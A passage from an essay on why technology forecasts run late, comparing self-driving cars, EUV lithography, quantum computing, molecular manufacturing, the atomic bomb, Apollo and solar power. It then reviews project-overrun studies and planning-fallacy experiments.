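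How much of this was "only engineering" is debatable. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person waving traffic through. Computer vision was changing quickly, and a forecaster in 2014 could not have known which methods would work. If Patel is right, the theory was less settled than it appeared from the smooth rides. Karpathy was not sure he agreed, and put more weight on the long list of cases to fix.

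### How many miles it takes to prove safety

A company that has built a safe car still has to show that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock worked out what this takes in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving fleet has the same death rate, p per mile, and drives n miles:

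chance of no deaths = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

For an unbroken record to be convincing at 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

A car only slightly safer than a human driver would also usually fail the test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and would pass only one time in twenty. A fleet ten times safer would pass about three times in four. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and miles driven before a major software update may no longer count.

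No company could do this with test cars alone, so the full proof had to come after the launch. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel more than two years after it had opened the Phoenix service to the public. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's figures for five metropolitan areas added up to 271 million driverless miles, almost exactly RAND's number. The total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June, or about a million every two days.

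Waymo's safety figures do not show that it has passed RAND's test. The company's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. The benchmark also covers the whole country, including fast rural roads where Waymo hardly drives.

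Serious injuries are common enough to allow a much clearer comparison. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 55 crashes. That implies about three crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers, a gap too large to be explained by luck. Human drivers have one such crash per 4.7 million miles, so 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show an improvement.

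Waymo did this analysis itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has also found a benefit. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute studied about 50 million of the company's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, though in Austin Waymo's rate was higher. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The results therefore apply to those roads, and we can infer little from them about how the cars would do on unfamiliar ones.

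### The service in late 2026

Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the end of October it was in 15. The company doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half in San Francisco and Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

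The most detailed numbers come from California, where operators have to file quarterly data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. Rides for the whole quarter, however, fell 3% from the previous quarter. Waymo stayed off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, which probably explains part of the drop.

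Over the same quarter, the cars drove 18% more miles, and the share driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing new areas, but the filings don't show which. Human taxi drivers also drive some miles without passengers, but if Waymo cannot reduce its share, it will have to earn its money on only about half its miles.

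The filings also include data on remote assistance. Karpathy complained that companies had not removed the driver, only moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", and Brooks wrote in January that cars were believed to need help every few miles. California's figures show that cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. That is far less often than Brooks had heard, although a car may also get advice without stopping. Cars still stopped once for every 25 rides, and the rate per mile did not improve from one quarter to the next.

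Nobody outside the company knows whether Waymo makes money in any city, but the accounts of its parent, Alphabet, are not encouraging. The division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division also includes other ventures, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Investors seem willing to wait. They put in $16 billion in February, and lenders added $5 billion in October.

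Tesla is now a real competitor to Waymo, though a much less proven one. In November 2026 it was running cars without a supervisor in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, while its San Francisco service still had a safety driver in every car. That month it passed Waymo in the number of driverless vehicles registered in Texas, but registration only permits a car to operate, and many may be parked. By October its unsupervised taxis had driven about 3.3 million miles in total, a tenth of what Waymo drives in California in a single quarter. Human drivers would average less than one serious-injury crash over 3.3 million miles, so even a perfect record would prove very little about their safety yet.

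### A decade late, or late and then fast

Karpathy disputes that self-driving took a decade, because he thinks it still hasn't happened at scale, by which he means that people no longer bother to get a licence. In October 2025 he called the deployments minimal and their economics poor. He used to lead a Waymo competitor's programme, prefers Tesla's approach and admitted to knowing little about Waymo's internals, but he is plainly right that self-driving is not yet in wide use. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo accounts for less than one mile in 10,000.

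The more favourable reading is that the technology was late and then spread quickly. Waymo was in five US cities at the start of 2026 and tripled that in ten months. People who expected it to stay small have also been wrong. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. He concedes that San Francisco got something that looks and feels like one eight years early, though he still objects to the remote helpers and to being dropped off down the street. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a car without a steering wheel, but paying passengers were riding in Cybercabs in Austin that September.

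Both readings can be correct because they concern different milestones. The first commercial use came about three years after the date Google forecast, a modest error compared with those in fusion forecasts. Self-driving cars are still not in wide use, and promises that implied they would be, like Musk's million robotaxis, are six years overdue.

Growth since then has also been too uneven to extrapolate with confidence. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months, and extended that trend to project a million by early 2026. The actual figure was a little over 400,000 in February 2026 and a little over 500,000 in October, so the latest doubling took about a year and a half. Software can be copied for free, but each new city needs cars, depots, maps, permits and staff.

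Waymo's recent forecasts have a mixed record. At the start of 2026 it promised to open in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando that year, and by September it was carrying passengers in all five. In February, after raising new funding, it spoke of opening in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine, none of them abroad.

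## Other technologies, late and on time

Fusion and self-driving cars are both famous for being late, so comparing only those two can't show how late technologies differ from punctual ones. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing computer chips, also came late, and large quantum computers and molecular manufacturing haven't arrived yet. The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and solar power came on time or early, at least by some forecasts.

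### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits with light. A lithography machine projects a pattern from a plate (the mask) onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist). A simple formula gives the smallest feature it can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k₁ depends mostly on the mask and the resist. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in the most advanced older machines, so it could potentially print much finer circuits.

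When the Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented early results from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1986, the audience "seemed unwilling to believe" his image was real (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). By the mid-1990s, chipmakers thought they would soon need something like it. Their shared roadmap called for a new kind of lithography to be ready for mass production by 2005, and a consortium led by Intel aimed to have an EUV machine "on the floor in 2004".

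How late that machine was depends on whether the consortium meant an early prototype or a machine ready for a chip factory, and VerWey describes it both ways. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, two years after the target, but the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 15 years after the target. ASML and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon made a clearer promise in the mid-2000s, when they told customers to expect production machines by 2009. ASML shipped its first in 2013, four years late, and mass production began six years after that.

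EUV lithography did not need new physics. The consortium had a working prototype by the time it closed in 2004, and researchers made the first EUV test chips in 2008. In *Lithographie EUV*, Kemp and Wurm (2006) expected chipmakers to choose EUV from the 32-nanometre generation onwards "if the technical and business challenges can be met". Chipmakers produced that generation and several later ones without EUV.

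The main obstacle was the brightness of the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, each of which reflects only about 70% of it. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* works out what a system with ten mirrors delivers:

0.7^10 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%

Other losses add to this, so the light source has to be extremely powerful. It produces light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. In April 2014, Nanowerk (2014) reported that the power achieved was 10 to 15 watts, when mass production needed at least 100 and the goal was 250. EUV could print good circuits at the time, but far too slowly to be profitable. Experimental machines could process only about 500 wafers a day, according to AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time*. Existing machines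 handled 175 to 275 an hour, or at least 4,200 a day.

The resist also had to change. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nanometres, so the same dose of energy contains a fourteenth as many photons. The relative random variation in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so it is almost four times larger with EUV. The resulting faults are hard to trace. According to SPIE's *EUV Delivers and Faces New Challenges*, the variation makes lines merge or holes fail to open in some prints and not in others, and masks and uneven resist add to the problem.

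EUV development usually had enough money, though funding was tight at times. When the US government stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s, Intel and its partners put in $250 million. In 2012, when the light source was still far too weak, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML. Sceptics' forecasts were no better than enthusiasts'. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV", but every leading-edge AI chip now depends on it.

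### Chips improved anyway

The 2005 deadline came from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Planners expected the trend to stall without a new lithography. EUV missed the deadline by 14 years, and the trend continued, because engineers improved the other terms in the formula. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised NA to 1.35. For repeating lines printed in a single exposure, k₁ can't go below 0.25, so the limit became:

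0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

To print even finer features, chipmakers split each pattern across several exposures, which is slow and expensive. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps this way, but only nine with EUV.

Chipmakers had improved older lithography machines before while newer ones were delayed. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) covers all ten generations of lithography machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009, before EUV. Three of the ten never caught on, and several others took years to do so. In 1991 the industry's planners expected 193-nanometre machines in 1996, and thought the older 248-nanometre machines could print nothing finer than 250 nanometres. Problems with the resist then delayed the new machines, and companies moved research money back to the old ones, which reached 130 nanometres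 in 2001. Work on lenses for a 157-nanometre generation that never caught on also led to better lenses for the 193-nanometre machines.

So forecasting a trend is different from forecasting any one of the methods behind it. Suppose three methods could each deliver the next improvement, and each has an even chance of being ready in time. If their problems are unrelated:

chance that at least one is ready = 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

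A bet on a particular method would lose half the time, while a bet on the trend would lose one time in eight. The real advantage of betting on the trend is smaller, because methods share problems. Problems with new resists, for instance, held back several generations of lithography at once.

The substitution also depended on conditions that many technologies lack. Customers wanted denser chips and didn't care how manufacturers printed them. The industry treated Moore's law as a target and moved people and money to whichever method could meet it, so the trend lasted partly because companies worked to sustain it. Sustaining it still became more expensive, and companies sometimes fell behind. Intel tried to make its 10-nanometre generation with multiple exposures and reached volume production about three years late.

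Adner and Kapoor also offer evidence on why some generations took over faster than others. Where a new machine could use existing masks and resists, and the old machine had little room to improve, the new machine became the market leader in three years on average. Where it needed new masks and resists, and the old machine could still improve, becoming the leader took more than 11 years, if it happened at all. The study covers every generation sold, so nobody picked the cases to fit the explanation. But it measures an old machine's room to improve by how much the machine did improve, and some of that improvement was an effect of the delay, because companies worked hardest on old machines when the new ones were late.

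### Quantum computers

In 2025, IBM claimed that the science of quantum computing "has been solved." Oskin had made a similar claim in the early 2000s, in *A Practical Architecture for Reliable Quantum Computers*: "No principle of physics prevents their realization—it is an engineering problem." That claim rested on the threshold theorem, which proves that if the error rate of the physical qubits is below a certain level, a machine's overall error rate can be made as small as desired by spreading each unit of information over more qubits. Each unit protected this way is called a "logical" qubit. Oskin also called the overhead daunting, since known methods took tens of thousands of elementary operations to carry out a single protected one.

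In ARDA's 2004 *Quantum Computation Roadmap*, which US intelligence agencies sponsored, a panel of experts set 2007 and 2012 goals for the first steps toward quantum computing. The 2007 goal included repeatedly correcting errors in a logical qubit. Physicists did this for limited kinds of error in 2011, but not for all the main kinds until 2021, 14 years late.

The overhead is easiest to see in an experiment on Google's Willow chip. Google used a scheme called the surface code, in which a logical qubit of "distance" d takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. As *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports, each increase of two in the distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. At distance 7 the logical qubit still failed in about 0.14% of cycles. IBM wants its Starling machine to run 100 million operations, which takes something like one failure in 100 million:

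0.0014 ÷ 0.00000001 = 140,000 ≈ 2.14^15.6

That means 16 more steps, a distance of 39 and about 3,000 physical qubits for each logical one. At that ratio, the 200 logical qubits planned for Starling would take about 600,000 physical qubits. Willow has 105. Engineers are still trying to improve the factor of 2.14, and better hardware that raised it to 4 would cut the requirement to about 1,250 physical qubits per logical qubit. IBM plans to use other codes that need only about 50 physical qubits per logical qubit, but those codes require connections between distant parts of the chip.

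Error correction can reduce the size of the programs a small machine can run. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest program that several leading machines could run successfully. Quantinuum's Helios ran 1,504 operations with bare physical qubits but only 40 with a simple form of error correction, though more elaborate codes would do better. Breaking a common type of encryption key would take about 250 million operations, more than 100,000 times as many as today's machines can run.

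Bare qubits have been improving steadily, and the best program size for Quantinuum's machines has doubled about every 1.4 years. If that continued:

250,000,000 ÷ 1,504 ≈ 166,000 ≈ 2^17.3

17.3 × 1.4 ≈ 24 years

That trend leads to 2050, and IBM's slower one to about 2070. Proctor and colleagues don't expect either trend to continue, because the error rate of qubits without error correction limits program size. Machines with good error correction could grow much faster. Company roadmaps that promise major scientific uses in the early 2030s depend on the switch to error correction, and require progress about four times as fast as it has been so far.

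Results from the second half of 2026 are encouraging. IBM (2026) announced in July that it had run 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits, with effective error rates a tenth of the physical ones. In October Google reported cutting errors roughly 40-fold when preparing the special quantum states that reliable calculation needs (Kitson, 2026, *Google improves reliability of quantum computers with more efficient technique*). That step could have used as much as 95% of a large machine's resources (EconoTimes, *Google says quantum technique cuts errors roughly 40-fold on Willow*). In November Quantinuum reached a record low failure rate of 0.0005% (Hughes, 2026, *A new record in quantum error correction*).

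In late November, IBM's date for Starling was still 2029, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. Amazon's cloud division and the start-up QuEra are aiming for fault tolerance by about mid-2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*). In 2020 IBM promised chips with 127, 433 and more than 1,000 qubits over the next three years, and delivered all three on schedule. But the number of qubits is a poor guide to what a machine can do. In the benchmark, a 156-qubit IBM machine managed 204 operations, far behind the 98-qubit Helios. Starling is meant to run about 40,000 times as many operations as IBM's July experiment. Outside experts will now examine the plan, since the US defence research agency DARPA has admitted IBM to the third stage of its verification programme (Gibson, 2026, *IBM a step closer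 to building a fault-tolerant quantum computer*).

### Molecular manufacturing

Eric Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing is further from being tested than quantum computing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992), he described machines that would build products by pushing reactive molecules into place one at a time. In the mid-2000s, some supporters expected a working fabricator of this kind within a decade. That decade ended about ten years ago, and nobody has built even a crude version.

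Experiments have confirmed the basic idea on a tiny scale. IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and a Japanese group used purely mechanical force to remove and replace single silicon atoms in 2003. But a speck of carbon weighing a millionth of a gram contains about 5 × 10^16 atoms, and a single tool placing one atom a second would take 1.6 billion years to build it. Drexler proposed having the machines build more machines, but somebody would first have to build one without the best tool for the job, which is another such machine.

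*A Matter of Size*, a 2006 report by the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what speeds, error rates and efficiencies molecular manufacturing systems might reach, or which research would lead to such systems. Forecasters therefore had no list of remaining steps to put dates on, whereas engineers working on fusion or EUV could at least compare their latest machine with the one they needed.

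Supporters also point to a lack of funding. The US government's nanotechnology programme, which began in 2000, spent most of its money on materials, chemistry and electronics, and almost none on Drexler's machines. The machines have never had the kind of trial that fusion got, so the failed forecast is weak evidence that they can't work.

### The bomb and the Moon

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a large technical project that succeeded, and its science was far less settled at the start than EUV's. Physicists produced the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Two weeks later Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, reported to President Roosevelt that there was a good chance of having a bomb in the first half of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, 16 days after that period ended.

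A British committee known as MAUD made an earlier, less accurate forecast in July 1941, estimating that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test came a year and a half after that. Measured to the test, the forecast missed by about 60% of its two-and-a-half-year horizon, the same error as Google's 2012 promise about self-driving cars. The project's reputation for finishing on time depends on measuring from late 1942, when the government had committed to it and the physicists knew much more.

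The project handled uncertainty by funding several approaches to the same problem. Nobody knew the best way to separate the explosive kind of uranium from the ordinary kind, so the Army built plants for three methods. It began constructing one plant before chemists had found a workable filter material. None of the three methods did the whole job well, and in the end operators ran uranium through all of them in turn. The project also used reactors to make plutonium as an alternative to uranium.

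Having more than one route helped in 1944, when physicists found that reactor-made plutonium would set itself off too early in the planned gun design. The Los Alamos laboratory reorganised itself around a harder design that used explosives to crush the plutonium, and tested it a year later. Meanwhile, work continued on the uranium bomb, which kept the gun design. A programme with a single route would have lost a year or more. The total cost was about $2 billion, but in wartime the bomb did not have to compete on price.

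For the Moon landing, the science was mostly known but nearly all the hardware was new. When President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, the United States had sent one person into space, for 15 minutes. Kennedy's deadline was the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969:

horizon ≈ 8.6 years

signed error ≈ −0.4 years

error ÷ horizon ≈ −5%

Apollo's deadline included a margin. NASA's planners thought a landing might be possible in 1967, and an early draft of Kennedy's speech named that year, but the agency's leaders asked for a looser deadline. NASA needed the extra time because a fire in January 1967 killed three astronauts and kept crews on the ground for 21 months. The landing came about a year and a half after the draft's date.

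Apollo pursued fewer approaches in parallel than the bomb project did. NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon and chose one in 1962. It saved time by testing all the stages of its Moon rocket together on the first flight instead of adding them one by one. At the peak, Congress gave NASA more than 4% of the federal budget, and Apollo cost about $25 billion in total. The goal was also unusually narrow, since NASA only had to land two people and bring them home, whatever each trip cost. Nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972, and if Kennedy had promised affordable travel there, that promise would still be unmet.

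### Solar power

Solar panels have run both far behind and far ahead of forecasts. In the mid-1970s a US government programme set out to cut their price to 50 cents a watt, in 1975 dollars, by the mid-1980s. Manufacturers reached that price around 2010, about 25 years late.

By then official forecasts had become far too cautious. In 2009 the International Energy Agency's main scenario had the world reaching 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016:

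horizon = 2030 − 2009 = 21 years

signed error = 2016 − 2030 = −14 years

error ÷ horizon ≈ −67%

In 2024 alone the world installed more than twice that amount. The agency's later forecasts repeated the mistake, showing yearly installations levelling off when installations in fact kept climbing.

The agency can fairly say that these were scenarios, not predictions. The 2009 scenario was conditional on governments adopting no new policies, and they adopted many. But policy alone doesn't explain the size of the miss. Prices fell by about 90% in the ten years after 2009 as production grew, a clear case of a learning curve, and the lower prices made further policies cheap.

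Solar panels needed no further breakthrough after Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954. Factories make panels by the million, so manufacturers can try a change and see the result within weeks. A panel is also useful at any size and works with ordinary wiring. Early buyers paid high prices for panels on satellites and in remote places, and subsidies, above all in Germany, later covered the extra cost for everybody else. As with chips, the trend continued even though many specialists were wrong about the method. They expected thin films to replace crystalline silicon, which still accounts for more than nine panels in ten.

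### Comparing the cases

The table sets the six cases beside fusion and self-driving cars.

| Technology | Result against forecast | Unsettled science | Test cycle | Other new parts needed | What buyers required | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 10 to 15 years late | Little | Months to years | Light source, mirrors, masks, resists | Over 100 wafers an hour, at a profit | Large, with gaps |
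| Quantum computers | Not arrived | Moderate | Months per chip | Fast error decoding, control systems | Beating ordinary computers at useful work | Large in recent years |
| Molecular manufacturing | Not arrived | Great | No complete test possible yet | Almost everything | Competing with ordinary factories | Very small |
| Atomic bomb | On time by the 1942 estimate | Great | Weeks for parts, one full test | Uranium or plutonium, explosives | A few working weapons, at any price | Nearly unlimited |
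| Moon landing | Five months early | Little | Months between flights | Almost everything | A safe return, at any price | Nearly unlimited |
| Solar power | 14 years early | Very little | Weeks | Few | Cheap power, with subsidies | Large subsidies |
| Fusion power | Decades late | Considerable | Years to decades | Magnets, heat-proof walls, fuel supply | Cheap, reliable electricity | Uneven |
| Self-driving cars | Years late | Some | Days for software, millions of miles for rare faults | Sensors, maps | Safer than a driver, and affordable | Large |

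Unsettled science is a poor predictor of which technologies arrive late. The bomb came close to its date despite a great deal of it, while EUV missed by a decade or more with little. The number of new parts is a poor predictor too, since Apollo was on time and needed more of them than almost any other technology on the list. But NASA could order all of its parts for a single purpose, whereas EUV depended on separate companies that each had to expect a profit from making masks, resists or mirrors. Short test cycles helped solar power, but the bomb and the Moon landing succeeded with very few full tests.

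Differences in what buyers required best match which technologies were late and which were on time. All the late technologies had to beat something cheap that already worked, such as older lithography or a human driver. The bomb and the Moon landing each had a single customer willing to pay any price, and subsidies protected solar power while it was expensive. The technologies that arrived on time also tended to be well funded, but EUV and self-driving cars received billions too and were late.

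The National Ignition Facility is a reason not to read too much into the pattern. It had ample money, a single goal and no customers, but it reached ignition about ten years late. Unlike the bomb project, it relied on one laser and on simulations that turned out to be wrong.

Six cases, chosen because their outcomes were already known, can't establish a cause. Suppose a feature with no effect on timing applies to three of the six at random. There are 20 ways to pick three cases from six, and two of them split the late cases perfectly from the others, so the feature has a 10% chance of looking decisive. With five such features to compare:

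chance that at least one looks decisive = 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Most of the forecasts that proved too early also came from developers with something to sell, whereas the solar forecast came from an outside agency and concerned wide use of a product already on sale. The three successes would look worse if judged by the 1941 estimate for the bomb, the 1967 date for the Moon landing and the 1970s price target for solar panels.

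## Records of many projects, and experiments on time estimates

Larger samples can separate causes of delay that a few famous cases can't. The sample that best tests the claim that only engineering remains comes from the chemical industry. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), uses confidential data on 44 commercial plants from 34 companies. The companies had been confident enough in all of these processes to pay for full-size plants. The study measures cost and output more than lateness, but a plant that opens on time and runs at half its capacity is still late in reaching its planned output.

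### Chemical plants with unproven steps

Merrow and colleagues counted a process step as unproven until it had run in a commercial plant, even if it had succeeded in a pilot plant. They also scored how well each project was defined, meaning how much its engineers had worked out about the site's layout, soil, and environmental and safety rules, and about the detailed design.

The companies supplied 106 usable cost estimates for 40 of the plants. Estimates made during research averaged 49% of the final cost. The average rose to 78% by the end of project definition and 93% when the design was nearly complete. These figures exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in what the plant was meant to produce. Together, those factors accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall, though companies often blamed them for their overruns.

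The study fits a formula to the rest:

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.0213I − 0.0114S + 0.00111C − dD

N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes to unproven steps. I is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble engineers had with impurity buildup during development. S is the number of steps, and C is the percentage of three minor items, such as land, that the estimate included. D is the definition score, from 2 (complete) to 8 (none). Its coefficient d is 0.0401 for a process that has worked at or near commercial scale and 0.0636 for one still in research.

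Take a six-step plant whose estimate covers one of the three minor items:

| Plant | N | I | D | Estimate ÷ final cost | Final cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar process, partly defined | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Half the cost in unproven steps, partly defined | 50 | 3 | 4 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| The same unproven process, still in research and barely defined | 50 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 2.31 |

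The unproven steps and their impurities add about 30% to the final cost of a plant whose design is fairly advanced. The biggest errors come from estimating before anyone has worked out the details.

Unproven steps, impurity problems and poor project definition explain 73% of the variation in the accuracy of the estimates, and the full formula explains 83%. Both percentages are somewhat inflated because Merrow and colleagues chose their variables after trying many others on the same plants. They warned that the formula would be less accurate for other plants.

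New technology also lowered the plants' output. In the second six months after start-up, the 43 plants with output data averaged 72% of their design capacity, and 22 of them missed the usual minimum goal of 85%. The nine plants with no unproven steps averaged 94%, and the other 34 averaged 66%. Each additional unproven step reduced output by about ten percentage points of design capacity. After accounting for unproven steps, the total number of steps made no difference, so complicated plants ran well if every step was proven.

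The study's most informative variable about settled theory is the source of the equations that describe how heat and materials flow through a plant. Engineers use these equations to size each piece of equipment, and they can take the numbers from earlier commercial plants or calculate them from theory. With other factors held equal, a plant whose equations all came from theory ran 33 percentage points further below capacity than one whose equations all came from earlier plants. Unproven steps alone explained about 45% of the variation in output, and adding this variable raised the figure to 80%.

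Companies trusted the theory enough to build plants, but it was not good enough to size the equipment. The problem was worst in plants that handled solids, which averaged 49% of capacity, compared with 84% for plants that handled liquids and gases. Merrow and colleagues suspected that engineers understood the behaviour of solids less well.

Building a smaller plant first did not clearly help either. The study found no relationship between companies' pilot plants and the accuracy of their estimates or the output of their commercial plants, though gaps in the data make this a weak result. It recommended that a demonstration use equipment of the same size as the commercial plant's.

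The study's one suggestive figure on timing is that start-up took an average of seven months, when companies had planned an average of three and a half. Most plants finished within four months, but a minority had very long delays, the worst lasting 34 months, which raised the average. Design errors rarely delayed construction. They usually appeared when operators first tried to run the plant, after companies had spent nearly all the money and the project had looked almost finished.

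The RAND sample compares commercial projects with one another, and those with more unproven steps had worse results. The Moon landing was on time despite its many new parts, but Apollo was not a commercial project, and cost hardly constrained it.

### Spacecraft and readiness levels

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) analysed the schedules of 28 NASA programmes in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. NASA grades technologies from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has flown a successful mission. For each programme, Dubos and colleagues averaged the components' levels at the start, weighted by cost, and rounded down. They then divided the extra time the programme took by the time originally planned, which is the same as signed error divided by horizon.

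| Level at start | What engineers had shown | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | 78% |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | 57% |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | 20% |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | 19% |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | 7% |

A simple curve fits these averages, with L standing for the level:

average delay = 8.29 × e^(−0.56L)

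Each step up the scale therefore cuts the expected delay by about 43%. The curve was fitted to five averages, each based on about six programmes, so its high R² (0.94) doesn't reflect how much individual programmes varied. At every level at least one finished almost exactly on schedule, while the curve for the worst delays is about two and a half times higher than the curve for the average. At level 4, the range is from no delay to more than 200%.

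All of these programmes began after the components had worked in a laboratory, so their managers could have claimed that only engineering remained. Yet the average delay was 78% for programmes that began at level 4 and 7% for those that began at level 8. To judge the claim, one therefore needs to know what has already worked and under what conditions.

### Flyvbjerg's database

The largest collection of project records belongs to Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who specialises in very large projects. It began with 258 projects and now has more than 16,000, Flyvbjerg told CleanTechnica (2024). Only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*. The other 91.5% includes projects that finished on time but over budget, so it is not the share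 that finished late, although people sometimes quote it that way.

Average overruns vary widely by type of project. *How big energy projects get done* gives mean cost overruns of 120% for nuclear power plants, 75% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for wind farms and 1% for solar farms. Nuclear plants also take 65% longer than planned, according to Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

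New nuclear plants still run very late, even though reactors have supplied electricity to grids since the 1950s. The physical laws are known, the models have been tested and full-size reactors are operating, so this is evidence that settled theory doesn't make a forecast date reliable. One reason for the delays is that builders treat each plant as a separate, complicated design in which almost everything has to be right the first time. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so the crew gets plenty of practice before a tenth of the work is done.

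Flyvbjerg's data are not public, and they include only completed projects, which probably improves nuclear power's apparent record most. But a team at Boston University found the same contrast, and reported that solar and transmission projects often finish early or under budget. Their data cover 662 energy projects in 83 countries, of which more than 60% went over budget, according to Air Quality News. Overruns on solar projects have shrunk over the decades while those on nuclear projects have grown, so experience evidently doesn't reduce overruns by itself.

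### Experiments on the planning fallacy

Project records show that estimates are too low, but not what the estimators were thinking. Psychologists have studied people's thinking about estimates with small tasks. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to believe their own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. They thought people concentrate on the steps of the task at hand (the inside view) and neglect how long such tasks usually take (the outside view).

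Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this on Canadian university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). The table gives average times in days for the tasks in four of their studies.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Share done by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Academic work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
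| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| Computer exercise, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Computer exercise, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Computer exercise, after applying past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

The thesis students took on average 64% longer than they predicted, although they were already close to finishing when the researchers phoned them. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average leaves out four students who had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records.

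Students who predicted a later finish did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 for the thesis. A forecaster can be good at ranking tasks by length and still be too optimistic about all of them.

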